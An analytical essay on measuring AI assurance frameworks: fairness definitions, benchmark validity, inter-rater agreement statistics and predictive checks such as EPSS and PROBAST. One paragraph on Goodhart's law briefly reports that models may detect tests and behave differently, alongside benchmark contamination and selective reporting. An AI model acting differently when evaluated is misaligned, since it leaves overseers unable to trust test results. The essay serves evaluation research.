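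*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give probabilities. It sets three conditions: a given score should mean the same probability in each group, people who go on to reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and people who don't reoffend should also have the same average score in each group. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates. Loosening the conditions slightly doesn't help much, and the result applies to human judges as well as software.

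"COMPAS is fair" therefore needs a separate line on the list for each definition of fairness, and the verdicts differ. If a framework requires fairness without choosing a definition, a vendor can pick one that its product already meets. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes a further problem in hiring systems that combine several vendors' products. Each vendor can optimise for a different definition and claim compliance, while the combined system meets none of them. The paper recommends documenting which definition each component uses and then testing the whole system.

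Assessors who agree to compare selection rates must still choose between a difference and a ratio, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that this choice can determine whether they detect discrimination. Suppose one employer selects 2% of men and 1% of women, and another selects 50% of men and 40% of women. A limit of five percentage points on the difference passes the first employer and fails the second. A rule that the lower rate must be at least four-fifths of the higher does the opposite.

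A score may also measure something other than what its name suggests. BBQ is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for social bias in language models. One question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In that data, BBQ accuracy ranked the models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do. Its average correlation with the reasoning tests was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure that companies report when they release a model.

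This evidence has limits. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on many tests at once and may explain part of the correlation. "Bias" may also cover several unrelated things, in which case good tests of it need not agree. Still, a framework that required BBQ accuracy above 95% as proof of low bias would set a precise threshold on a score that may mostly measure reasoning.

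Benchmark developers often give no evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that a score measures the quality it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

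Pass rates can also hide how serious the failures are. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 166 of 210 safety benchmarks relied mainly or only on the proportion of passes and failures, and that 36 distinguished levels of harm. The housing office's 75% has this weakness, because the 50 errors that caseworkers missed could be misspelt street names or families wrongly refused a home. The city could fix this by setting a separate, higher threshold for errors that make someone lose their benefit.

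### When people and systems adapt to the measure

A measure that works at first may stop working once people have a reason to do well on it. This is Goodhart's law, and *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it. The paper gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the vehicle's performance until the test was over. In AI, the adaptation may be accidental. OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had got into GPT-4's training data, so some of the model's success may have come from having seen the questions. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in use. Developers can also choose which results to publish. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*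 (Kearns, 2026) cites evidence that selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard.

Caseworkers could adapt to the housing office's test too. If they noticed that planted applications never had a phone number, their catch rate would rise while they missed as many real errors as before. The assessor could make this harder by building each test from fresh copies of real mistakes, and could compare the catch rate with the number of errors later found on appeal.

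Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures together and having each expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works. Both ideas fit well with thresholds. They also want oversight to rely more on procedures than on fixed metrics. Engineers, independent researchers and affected people would meet regularly to ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure. These meetings could reveal harms that no existing metric covers, but the group would still need to write down what counts as failure before looking at the results.

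The claim that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is happening overstates how fast they adapt. A finished model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test, and most adaptation comes when the developer trains the next version. Assessors therefore have some time to replace the questions.

### Whether to leave some terms open

There are good reasons not to set one number in a framework that thousands of organisations will use. Catching 90% of errors might be far too low a standard for cancer scans and needlessly high for software that sorts office email. The work of oversight also varies. Langer and colleagues observe that overseeing a self-driving vehicle may take hours of sustained attention, whereas overseeing a hiring system may require training in ethical reasoning. Some choices also need moral judgement. No statistic can settle which kind of error in COMPAS is more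 unjust, and a standards committee that chose one definition for every court, bank and hospital would probably choose badly for many of them.

These reasons justify leaving the choice of measure to someone closer to the system, but someone still has to make it. A framework can delegate the choice and still be testable if it requires the organisation to write the measure down before the assessment. A suitable clause would be: "Before each assessment, the operator shall record which errors reviewers must catch, what share of them, how the assessor will test this, and what the operator will do if reviewers fall short." The clause contains no number, but every organisation that follows it ends up with a claim that an assessment could disprove. UL 4600 works in much this way. The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar for medical devices that use AI. According to Gasser and colleagues,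 it requires a plan that sets out in advance how a system may change and how the changes will be checked.

A framework that lets organisations set their own threshold must also have them define how to measure what it applies to. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose that an organisation should act, for example by deploying a system, only when its confidence that the evidence justifies the action exceeds a threshold. The organisation sets the threshold, but they require it to be "specified ex ante" and expect it to be higher where lives are at stake. They describe the confidence score as a "conceptual construct" and leave open how to calculate it, so a hospital that wrote down only "confidence above 0.9" would have a threshold on an undefined scale. Srivastava and Sah recognise this, and expect each organisation to choose an established estimation method and show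 that its confidence levels match observed frequencies where anyone can check them. The hospital would also have to record its choice of method before the assessment.

An organisation that sets its own threshold may set a low one. The city could have required a catch rate of 50% and passed comfortably with 75%. But residents could then have read the figure and asked why missing half the errors was acceptable, which they could not have done if the only requirement was to be "effective". A regulator could also require someone who gains nothing from a pass to approve the threshold. Another problem with letting organisations choose their own measures is harder to avoid. If two cities choose different measures, nobody can use the results to tell which has better oversight.

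Terms that depend on judgement can also be measured. Suppose the city promises that its letters treat applicants with respect. It could ask nine people, some of them applicants, to read 100 randomly chosen letters, and count a letter as disrespectful if at least five readers think so. If more than three letters are disrespectful by this count, the city would accept that its claim is wrong. It would still need to check whether nine other readers would object to the same letters.

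## Checking that two assessors reach the same verdict

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently independent assessors reach the same rating when given the same evidence. If one assessor rates a company's AI controls "advanced" and another, reading the same documents, rates them "basic", the rating a buyer sees depends more on the assessor than on the company. A company that chooses its own assessor can also shop around for a lenient one.

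Checking whether assessors reach the same verdict takes only a few assessors, one set of evidence and a rule against conferring, but many researchers skip it. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers partly to illustrate different failings, so the share across the field may be lower.

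### Cohen's kappa

The percentage of cases on which assessors agree is misleading when most systems get the same verdict. Suppose that assessors A and B each judge the same 100 systems:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 80 | 8 |
| A fails | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85. But A passes 88% of the systems and B passes 87%, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.87 (both pass) plus 0.12 × 0.13 (both fail), which comes to 0.7812, or 78%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

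κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. If A and B had agreed on 43 passes and 42 fails, with the same 15 disagreements, agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.70.

Assessors who rarely fail anything can get a low kappa even if they seldom disagree, so the statistic could seem too harsh on them. But people use assurance frameworks largely to find the bad systems, and A and B often disagree about which those are. B passed seven of the 12 systems that A failed, so a supplier that A has failed has good reason to ask for B instead. Publishers should print the whole table so that readers can work this out for themselves.

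### How the choice of statistic changes the headline

Many frameworks have several levels, and plain kappa counts a difference of one level as just as bad as a difference of three. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps as worse:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed disagreement) / (average disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, the disagreement is the number of levels between the two ratings. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number.

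Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, published their raw scores, so anyone can follow the calculation. Their framework builds on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. An assessor inspects specified files in a software project and scores each security control from 0 to 3. A program then uses the scores to work out how feasible each attack is. Two assessors tested the scoring by independently rating 15 controls in each of two open-source projects. Their scores matched in 18 of the 30 cases (60%), differed by one level in 11 cases and differed by two levels in one.

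Plain kappa for these ratings is 0.41. The assessors were 0.433 levels apart on average, against 1.038 expected by chance, so linear-weighted kappa is 1 − 0.433/1.038, or 0.58. Squaring the gaps gives averages of 0.500 and 1.838, so quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.73. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, 0.41 and 0.58 are "moderate" agreement and 0.73 is "substantial". Caban points out that this scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. For ratings that decide whether a system may be deployed or complies with rules, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, though nobody has shown that this is the right threshold.

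The appropriate weighting depends on how much a one-level difference can change the result. In this framework it can change the result a lot, because the program gives an attack the worst feasibility rating if any core defence against it scores 0. In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other gave a higher score. Huang and colleagues expect such differences to have little effect on the results, since nearly all were of a single level. Running the program on the second assessor's scores would show whether they are right.

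Huang and colleagues also write that, with the files and scoring rules fixed, the scores depend on what the files contain "rather than discretionary interpretation". The trial contradicts this, since two people with the same files and rules gave different scores in 40% of cases. The framework is deterministic only once the scores are set. Huang and colleagues proved, for example, that strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible, and all 302 of their formal checks passed, but those proofs take the scores as given.

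Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa, but it can handle any number of assessors and missing ratings. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each assessor gives each rating, whereas alpha pools everyone's ratings, so one consistently harsh assessor lowers alpha more. Kilem Gwet's statistics assume less chance agreement when most ratings fall in one category. For the 100 systems above, alpha is 0.32, close to kappa, but Gwet's AC1 is 0.81. A publisher who picks a statistic after seeing the results can therefore report either poor or excellent agreement from the same verdicts.

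### Severity ratings from eight people

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of statistic. It lists security threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents buy things for people. One rater scored the threats with AIVSS, the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System. Eight other people, from universities and industry, then rated 25 of them. All eight rated the same five threats, and each also rated one of two batches of ten, for a total of 120 ratings.

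The raters answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, such as how far the attack exploits an agent's memory or its use of tools, rather than choosing a severity level themselves. The researchers calculated a score out of 10 from the answers and converted it into a severity band such as Medium or High. Two raters' answers put the same threat in the same band 92% of the time. Gwet's AC2, a weighted version of AC1, was 0.98. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, but its 95% interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98, so on that measure 25 threats were too few to rule out mediocre agreement.

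The bands also hide some disagreement. Ten of the 21 questions concern features of AI agents, and raters answer each with 0, 0.5 or 1. If one rater answers 0 to one of these questions and another answers 1, their overall scores differ by only about 0.5. The Medium band runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so two raters could disagree on several questions and still both rate a threat Medium. This robustness suits a manager deciding which threats to deal with first, but it is less reassuring for an engineer who wants to know why a threat is severe, because the published agreement figures cover only the bands.

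### A kappa from seven ratings

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use, from 1 ("currently deployable") to 4 ("speculative"). An engineer with no previous involvement re-rated seven of them, chosen at random. Ansari took good precautions, sealing the original ratings before seeing the engineer's and deciding in advance to measure agreement with quadratic weights. Their ratings matched on five of the seven and differed by one level on the other two.

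The paper's abstract gives a kappa of 0.74, almost the same as the quadratic kappa for the security framework, but it is based on seven ratings, compared with 30 for the security framework. Ansari calls the estimate fragile because agreement on one more mechanism would have raised it to 0.87. Plain kappa for the same seven ratings would have been 0.53.

The two disagreements are more informative than the coefficient. One concerned cryptographic signatures on the actions that an AI model takes through other software. Ansari examined four vendors and considered the signatures "currently deployable" because two already offered them. The engineer wanted the complete chain of signed records to be in use. They agreed on the facts but differed on where "deployable" starts, which one more sentence in the definition would settle. A trial this small cannot give a usable estimate of reliability, but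 it can reveal badly defined levels before anyone relies on them.

### Psychiatrists who applied different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored the same 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. They had a written description of each level and had first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences.

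Alpha ranged from −0.20 to 0.21 across the eight factors and was negative for four of them. For three of those four, the 95% interval included zero, so agreement was about what chance would produce. Agreement on the fourth, "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", was clearly worse than chance, with an alpha of −0.20 (interval −0.24 to −0.16). The psychiatrists also disagreed more over replies about suicidal thoughts than over replies about ADHD.

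The negative figure reflects assessors consistently applying different standards, not guessing. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist reported giving high marks only when the chatbot explicitly told the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

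Averaging the scores does not resolve the disagreement. A 4 and a 2 average to 3, which on the rubric means a reply that has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, and neither psychiatrist thought the reply fit that description.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that more training would not help, because the disagreement comes from clinical values, not misunderstanding. The interviews support this for boundaries, but part of the disagreement also comes from the rubric. Its level 2 reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", which leaves no obvious level for a reply that has no disclaimer but does not overstep. Coefficients like alpha also tend to be lower when the rated items are similar, and all the replies came from four well-known models. The panel was also small, with only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States.

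One could split the boundaries factor into separate questions. The three can tell whether a reply states that it comes from an AI by reading it, and they would probably agree almost every time. Whether every reply ought to state this is a policy question. Jafari and colleagues want experts to declare their standards before they start, and want researchers to keep the resulting ratings separate. That suits research, but a regulator or a buyer needs one verdict, so the framework's publisher should choose a standard and defend it openly. Otherwise the verdict depends on who is assessing. Assessors can apply a rule they disagree with, as judges do.

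### Why some ratings are more reliable than others

Comparing coefficients across the four trials proves little, because the trials used different scales and statistics, and rating security files differs in many ways from rating bedside manner. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence, because the same people rate both easy and hard items.

Caban and three language models independently answered four questions about each of the 55 papers. Alpha was 0.83 for which agreement statistic a paper reported, which a reader can look up, but 0.54 for whether the statistic suited the study's design, which takes judgment. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) describes a similar pattern among people who sorted the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three classes. Their overall agreement was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.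 Agreement was highest for duties to produce documents and lowest where raters had to judge whether a requirement concerned a source of risk specific to AI.

The disagreements in the security trial are also consistent with this. Huang and colleagues found that they clustered where a project's documentation described a practice but no file showed that anyone enforced it. For one project, one assessor gave vulnerability scanning a 0 and the other gave it a 2, the only two-level gap in the trial. In half of their 18 exact agreements, by contrast, both found nothing and gave a 0.

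Reliable ratings need evidence that an assessor can inspect and levels defined by something observable. For example, Huang and colleagues' framework has four levels for limiting how often someone can query a system: no limit, a fixed limit, a limit for each customer, and a limit that adapts. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models assess legal compliance, by contrast asked legal experts to score documents from 1 to 5, where 4 means a "high probability of compliance" and 5 a "very high probability". Two lawyers could read a document the same way and still disagree about where "very high" begins. Setting the line at, say, 90% would at least give them the same scale.

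Anchors are not enough where people disagree about what is good, as the psychiatrists' detailed rubric shows. Requiring inspectable evidence can also make the checks shallow, because the easiest way to get assessors to agree is to ask only whether a document exists. A test result, such as the housing office's catch rate, is a better anchor than a document's existence, and two assessors can agree on it just as easily.

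These trials probably also overstate the agreement buyers would get in practice. The security assessors worked from a fixed list of files, whereas an auditor visiting a company often decides which records to read and whom to interview. A trial would include that variation only if two teams audited the same company separately.

### Agreeing and being wrong

When two assessors disagree on a pass or fail, at least one of them is wrong. A and B disagreed on 15 of their 100 systems, so they made at least 15 mistakes between them. They could also both be wrong on any or all of the 85 systems where they agreed. Agreement is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy rating.

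Assessors can agree on a wrong answer because they share the same evidence. If a company's policy says that staff test its models every month, but staff never do, two assessors who rely on the policy will both pass the company. Assessors can also agree on a score that is too low. In the security trial, both assessors gave both projects a 0 for keeping an audit trail because the rules require a 0 when the specified files don't show one, but an organisation that runs the software may keep excellent logs elsewhere. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can make attacks look more feasible than they are.

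Assessors may also agree because they share a background or a method. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* warns that agreement among raters with the same professional profile shows that they are consistent, but not that their interpretation is valid. In the AIVSS study, 111 of the 120 ratings matched the original rater's band, but that band was one person's judgement. An extreme case is *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026), which scores passages of UNICEF's guidance on AI and children for gaps in governance. It reports agreement of about 0.99 between three "coders", but these are the strict, moderate and loose settings of one rule-based scoring program. The figure shows that the scores hardly depend on the setting, but not that an independent person would give similar scores.

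The same problem arises when the assessors are language models, since two models may both give longer answers higher scores. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes comparing a model's scores with those of human experts before using them for governance decisions, with a stricter standard for high-risk cases. It also proposes having the model score a short and a long version of the same content to see whether the score changes. This can reveal a bias that every assessor shares, which no agreement statistic can do. Predictive validity, which is whether a rating forecasts later outcomes such as incidents, is a separate matter.

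## Checking that the verdict predicts anything

Two assessors who agree that a system is "low risk" can both be wrong, and the surest way to find out is to wait and see which systems have incidents. A rating has predictive validity if it forecasts a later outcome that was not an input to the rating. It can do this without having construct validity, which means measuring the quality it is named after. Suppose big companies score well for "governance maturity" mainly because they write more documents, and have fewer incidents because they can afford more testers. The score would then forecast incidents while measuring little besides company size, and it would mislead anyone who used it to judge a small company with excellent controls.

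### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

A publisher who calls a framework "validated" may mean any of these:

1. Experts endorse it. People with relevant experience read it, or hear it described, and think it is sound. They may notice a gap, but they are guessing how well it would work.
2. A team pilots it on a few real systems. This shows that people can carry out the procedure, and often reveals confusing questions. Without anything to compare the results with, it can't show that they are right.
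3. Its ratings correlate with related measures. A maturity score should rise with, say, the share of a company's models that an inspector finds in its inventory, and should have little to do with the length of its policy documents. This is evidence of construct validity, though two measures can also agree because they share a flaw.
4. Its ratings predict later outcomes. Researchers record the ratings, wait, and count incidents.
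5. Organisations that use it do better in a controlled comparison. Researchers have some organisations adopt the framework while others carry on as before, and compare the results.

A framework may predict which systems are unsafe without making any of them safer, just as a thermometer detects a fever without curing it. Prediction is enough for a buyer who only wants to compare suppliers, but a company deciding whether to spend six months adopting a framework needs the controlled comparison to find out whether adoption improves safety.

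Random assignment is best for that comparison, because organisations that volunteer are probably more careful to begin with. Where it is impractical, Berman and colleagues point to substitutes from health and education research, such as difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. They also distinguish efficacy (whether a tool can work in ideal conditions) from effectiveness (whether it has an impact in ordinary use). If a framework's inventors guide every participant through it, the trial tests only efficacy.

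### Working through a prediction check

A framework's publisher forecasts that 5% of the systems it rates "low risk" and 20% of those it rates "high risk" will have an incident within a year. Researchers follow 100 of each:

| Rating | Systems | Incidents forecast | Systems with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 100 | 5 | 12 |
| High risk | 100 | 20 | 14 |
| Total | 200 | 25 | 26 |

Systems rated high-risk had incidents only two percentage points more often than the other group, and the margin of error on that difference is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.14 × 0.86/100), or about nine points. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from about −7 to +11 points, a range that includes zero but not the 15 points the publisher forecast.

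Statisticians call this kind of separation "discrimination" and often measure it with the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen system that had an incident was rated worse than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Here the AUC is 0.52. It would have been only 0.67 even if both forecasts had been exactly right, because two categories can't sort systems very finely.

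The forecast rates also don't match the observed ones, which is a failure of calibration. The evidence contradicts the low-risk forecast, because if the true rate were 5%, a group of 100 systems would have 12 or more incidents only about once in 230 trials. The evidence doesn't settle the high-risk forecast by itself, because a true rate of 20% would produce 14 or fewer incidents about 8% of the time.

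A publisher could hide all this by reporting only the totals, since 25 forecast incidents against 26 actual ones looks excellent. Readers can guard against that by comparing the forecasts with a simpler one that gives every system the same 12.5% chance of an incident, the average of the publisher's two figures. The simpler forecast has a mean squared error of 0.113 and the framework's forecasts have 0.117, so the ratings made the forecasts slightly less accurate.

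Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If incidents had occurred in 10 low-risk and 40 high-risk systems, the publisher could have corrected the forecasts by doubling them. When both groups have nearly the same incident rate, changing the forecast percentages can't make the ratings useful.

The publisher's one good reply is that owners of the high-risk systems may have fixed them after seeing the rating, while owners of the low-risk systems relaxed, which would make the two groups' incident rates more similar. Researchers can prevent this by keeping the ratings sealed for the year, though they would have to speak up if a system was about to hurt somebody. If they can't keep the ratings sealed, they can record what each owner changed. If the publisher offers this explanation only after seeing the results and has no record of changes, it is an excuse. A study may need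 thousands of systems if incidents are rare.

### Software vulnerabilities: CVSS and EPSS

Researchers have compared two widely used computer security scores in this way. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how complex an attack would be and what damage it could do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Both come from FIRST, an international forum of security incident teams. Companies use such scores to decide which flaws to patch first, because they can't keep up with all of them.

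Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) describe and test the third version of EPSS in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. They matched 192,035 published vulnerabilities with attacks recorded by four organisations' sensor networks between July 2016 and December 2022. The sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 of the vulnerabilities, or 6.4%. A machine-learning model made its forecasts from 1,477 facts about each vulnerability, such as its age, its vendor and whether anyone had published code for exploiting it. The team checked the model's forecasts for the 30 days from 1 December 2022 against the sensor records.

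They reported two measures, which an earlier paper, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), also used. Efficiency is the share of the vulnerabilities selected for patching that attackers do exploit. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the selection includes. The last two columns below follow from them:

| Patching by | Efficiency | Coverage | Patches per 100 exploited vulnerabilities | Exploited vulnerabilities patched |
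|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 6.5% | 32.3% | 497 | 32 |
| EPSS, version 3 | 78.5% | 67.8% | 86 | 68 |

A company that followed EPSS would have done about a sixth of the work and caught twice as many of the exploited vulnerabilities. These figures depend on where the company sets its cut-off, since a lower one raises coverage but reduces efficiency. The 2019 paper avoided this problem by comparing strategies at equal coverage. Patching everything with a CVSS score of at least 7 covered 62.7% of exploited vulnerabilities and required 2,773 patches, whereas following the first EPSS model required 1,091 for the same coverage.

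The test is weaker because the people who built EPSS also ran it, and because FIRST does not share the underlying data or code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). Outsiders can still download the scores for any day and compare them with other records of attacks. *FORGE* (2026) reports that a researcher named Parla found EPSS scores were often low or missing when severe vulnerabilities entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

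Part of the forecasting task was also easy. The sensors recorded 6.4 million vulnerability-days of attacks, counting each day a vulnerability was attacked separately, or an average of over 500 days per exploited vulnerability. Many of the vulnerabilities counted as exploited in December 2022 had presumably been under attack for months, and predicting that attacks will continue is easier than predicting where they will start. *Ties at the Top* (2026), a later comparison of CVSS and EPSS, uses a harder test that excludes vulnerabilities already in the government catalogue on the day of the decision.

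*FORGE* goes further and objects that nobody has validated either score "against actual exploitation attempts". That is wrong about EPSS, because the sensors detect exploitation attempts. A fair criticism is that the sensors don't show whether those attempts succeeded.

The poor result for CVSS contradicts the claim that patching the highest scores first is a good way to get ahead of attackers, but not the claim that CVSS measures severity. *Ties at the Top* points out that the basic CVSS score describes a vulnerability's properties, not the chance that anyone will exploit it. EPSS doesn't estimate the damage an attack would cause, so a bank might reasonably patch a ruinous flaw that attackers are unlikely to exploit before a minor one that they probably will.

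CVSS was also the industry standard while it predicted exploitation this badly, so endorsement is weak evidence that a score predicts anything. The EPSS group uses the expertise of its more than 170 members to design its model, but it judges the model against records of attacks.

Comparing the scores only with each other would not have shown which to use. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) describes a study in which Koscinski and colleagues applied CVSS, EPSS and two other systems to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities. Only five vulnerabilities appeared in all four top-100 lists. Four unrelated lists would share fewer than one on average, so the systems have something in common. But their disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong. It may even be harmless, since *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) stresses that CVSS and EPSS measure fundamentally different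 things.

### Clinical prediction models: PROBAST

PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool, is a medical instrument that is closer to an AI assurance framework, because it rates how people built a model. It covers clinical prediction models, such as a formula for a patient's chance of a stroke. Reviewers answer 20 questions about the patients studied, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. They rate the whole model "high risk of bias" if it does badly in any one of these areas.

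If sloppy methods make a model look better than it is, its performance should drop on new patients. Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, using cardiovascular models published between 1990 and 2015. Pairs of reviewers who did not know how the models had later performed first rated 102 of them with the full PROBAST tool. The team then made a short form from six of the tool's 20 questions, which a trained assistant could answer in 15 minutes. On the same 102 models, the short form flagged 96 of the 98 that the full tool had rated high-risk and none of the other four.

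Assistants used the short form to rate all 556 models that somebody had tested on new patients. For 1,147 of those tests, Venema and colleagues could compare the model's AUC in the original patients with its AUC in the new ones. They measured the change as a share of the model's advantage over guessing. A fall from 0.70 to 0.60, for example, is a 50% loss, because the advantage shrinks from 0.20 to 0.10.

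The median change was −0.9% for low-risk models and −11.7% for high-risk models. After adjusting for differences such as sample size and how closely the new patients resembled the original ones, the team estimated a gap of 16.8 percentage points (95% interval 6.1 to 27.6). That gap means a difference in the new AUC of about 0.07 for a model with an original AUC of 0.90, and about 0.02 for one that started at 0.60. These results support the claim that PROBAST ratings predict a loss of discrimination, at least for cardiovascular models.

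A hospital choosing between two models would still get little help from the rating, because 95% of the 556 models were rated high-risk and both candidates probably would be too. The label is also a weak guide to how any particular model will perform, since discrimination improved by 2.6% or more in a quarter of the tests of high-risk models. Models that failed fewer of the six questions generally lost less discrimination, so the number of failed questions may be more useful than the label.

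Only 28 of the 1,147 tests involved a low-risk model, which also weakens the evidence. The team couldn't check whether the ratings predict calibration, because the original articles reported it too rarely and in too many different ways. A low-risk model might rank patients well and still estimate every patient's risk at double the true value.

Reliability was also poor. The two reviewers using the full tool gave the same overall rating 90% of the time, but because nearly every model was rated high-risk, Cohen's kappa was only 0.33. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* collected PROBAST ratings from 139 reviews and also found low agreement between raters. PROBAST shows that a rating can predict something even if assessors often disagree about its details, though it would probably predict better if they agreed more.

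In 2025 a new version, *PROBAST+AI*, extended the tool to models that use machine learning. It separates the quality of a model's development from the risk of bias in its evaluation, so a reviewer can record that a team built a model well but tested it badly. It has 16 questions on development and 18 on evaluation, according to *PROBAST+AI*, an article by Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explaining the update. Venema and colleagues' result may not apply to the new version, because they tested six questions from the older tool on models published no later than 2015. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the study with the new questions and newer models.

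### The Carnegie Mellon assurance framework

At FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented a framework that relies on much the same premise as PROBAST. The US standards agency NIST and a university centre sponsored by the accountancy firm PwC helped fund the work.

Assessors from outside the organisation identify the people in six roles, from the leaders who commissioned an AI system to the members of the public it affects. They interview these people and collect the data, code and documents behind the system. They then fill in a matrix that follows the system from the original business case to monitoring after launch. The matrix has 41 headings, and assessors rate each one twice, once for the process that the team followed and once for the outcome. Under "organizational feasibility", the four levels are:

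| Level | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | The team "has not considered how the task being solved is accomplished today" or how the system will fit in | "The status quo is better than the AI system" in every relevant respect |
| Basic | The team has considered how people do the task today and "taken some steps to understand one aspect", but could still seek approval for how the system will fit in | The system matches some existing best practices, but requires major changes to workflows and does not fit the business model well |
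| Intermediate | The team "has approval/buy-in" for how the system will fit in or change the business, with "some room for improvement" | The system matches most best practices and, despite major changes to workflows, fits the business model overall |
| Industry-Leading | The same sentence about approval, without the remark about room for improvement | The system "aligns with existing best practices and fits into the business model" |

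The line between Basic and Intermediate is fairly easy to check in the process column, since a manager either approved the plan or didn't. The vague line between Intermediate and Industry-Leading matters less because it doesn't affect the overall grade. A system earns the top grade if all its ratings are Intermediate or better.

The lower levels matter much more, because one Lagging rating puts the whole system in the second-lowest grade, "lack of compliance with baseline industry expectations". (The lowest grade means that the assessors did not get enough access.) If an assessor wrongly gave Lagging 2% of the time, independently for each of the 82 ratings, a system that deserved the top grade would have a 1 − 0.98^82, or 81%, chance of getting the second-lowest. PROBAST has a similar rule, and it put nearly every model in its worst category. Kim and colleagues report no trial in which two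 assessors rated the same system separately, and three of the six experts they consulted thought that inconsistent judgements or differences in skill could cause errors.

The evidence for the framework comes from two pilots and those six experts. One pilot examined a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where the team interviewed four employees. The other examined a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. Each interview took one or two hours.

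The interviews revealed serious problems. The document tool was developed because of pressure to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Its developers had not properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, a staff member who used the system wanted concrete information about its effects on applicants but had no way to get it.

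Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the framework diagnoses problems effectively, but the pilots show only what the assessors found. Nobody had compiled a separate list of each system's problems, so we can't calculate coverage (the share of real problems that the assessors found) or efficiency (the share of their findings that were real problems). A capable interviewer without the matrix might have heard the same complaints. The document tool had also already failed, and a known failure is much easier to explain than to predict.

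The first pilot was not an independent test either, because the team used interviews from that pilot to design the matrix, then applied it to the same system. The team also didn't collect information on outcomes in either pilot, such as the data used or how well the model performed, so the outcome column, which is half of the matrix, remains almost untested.

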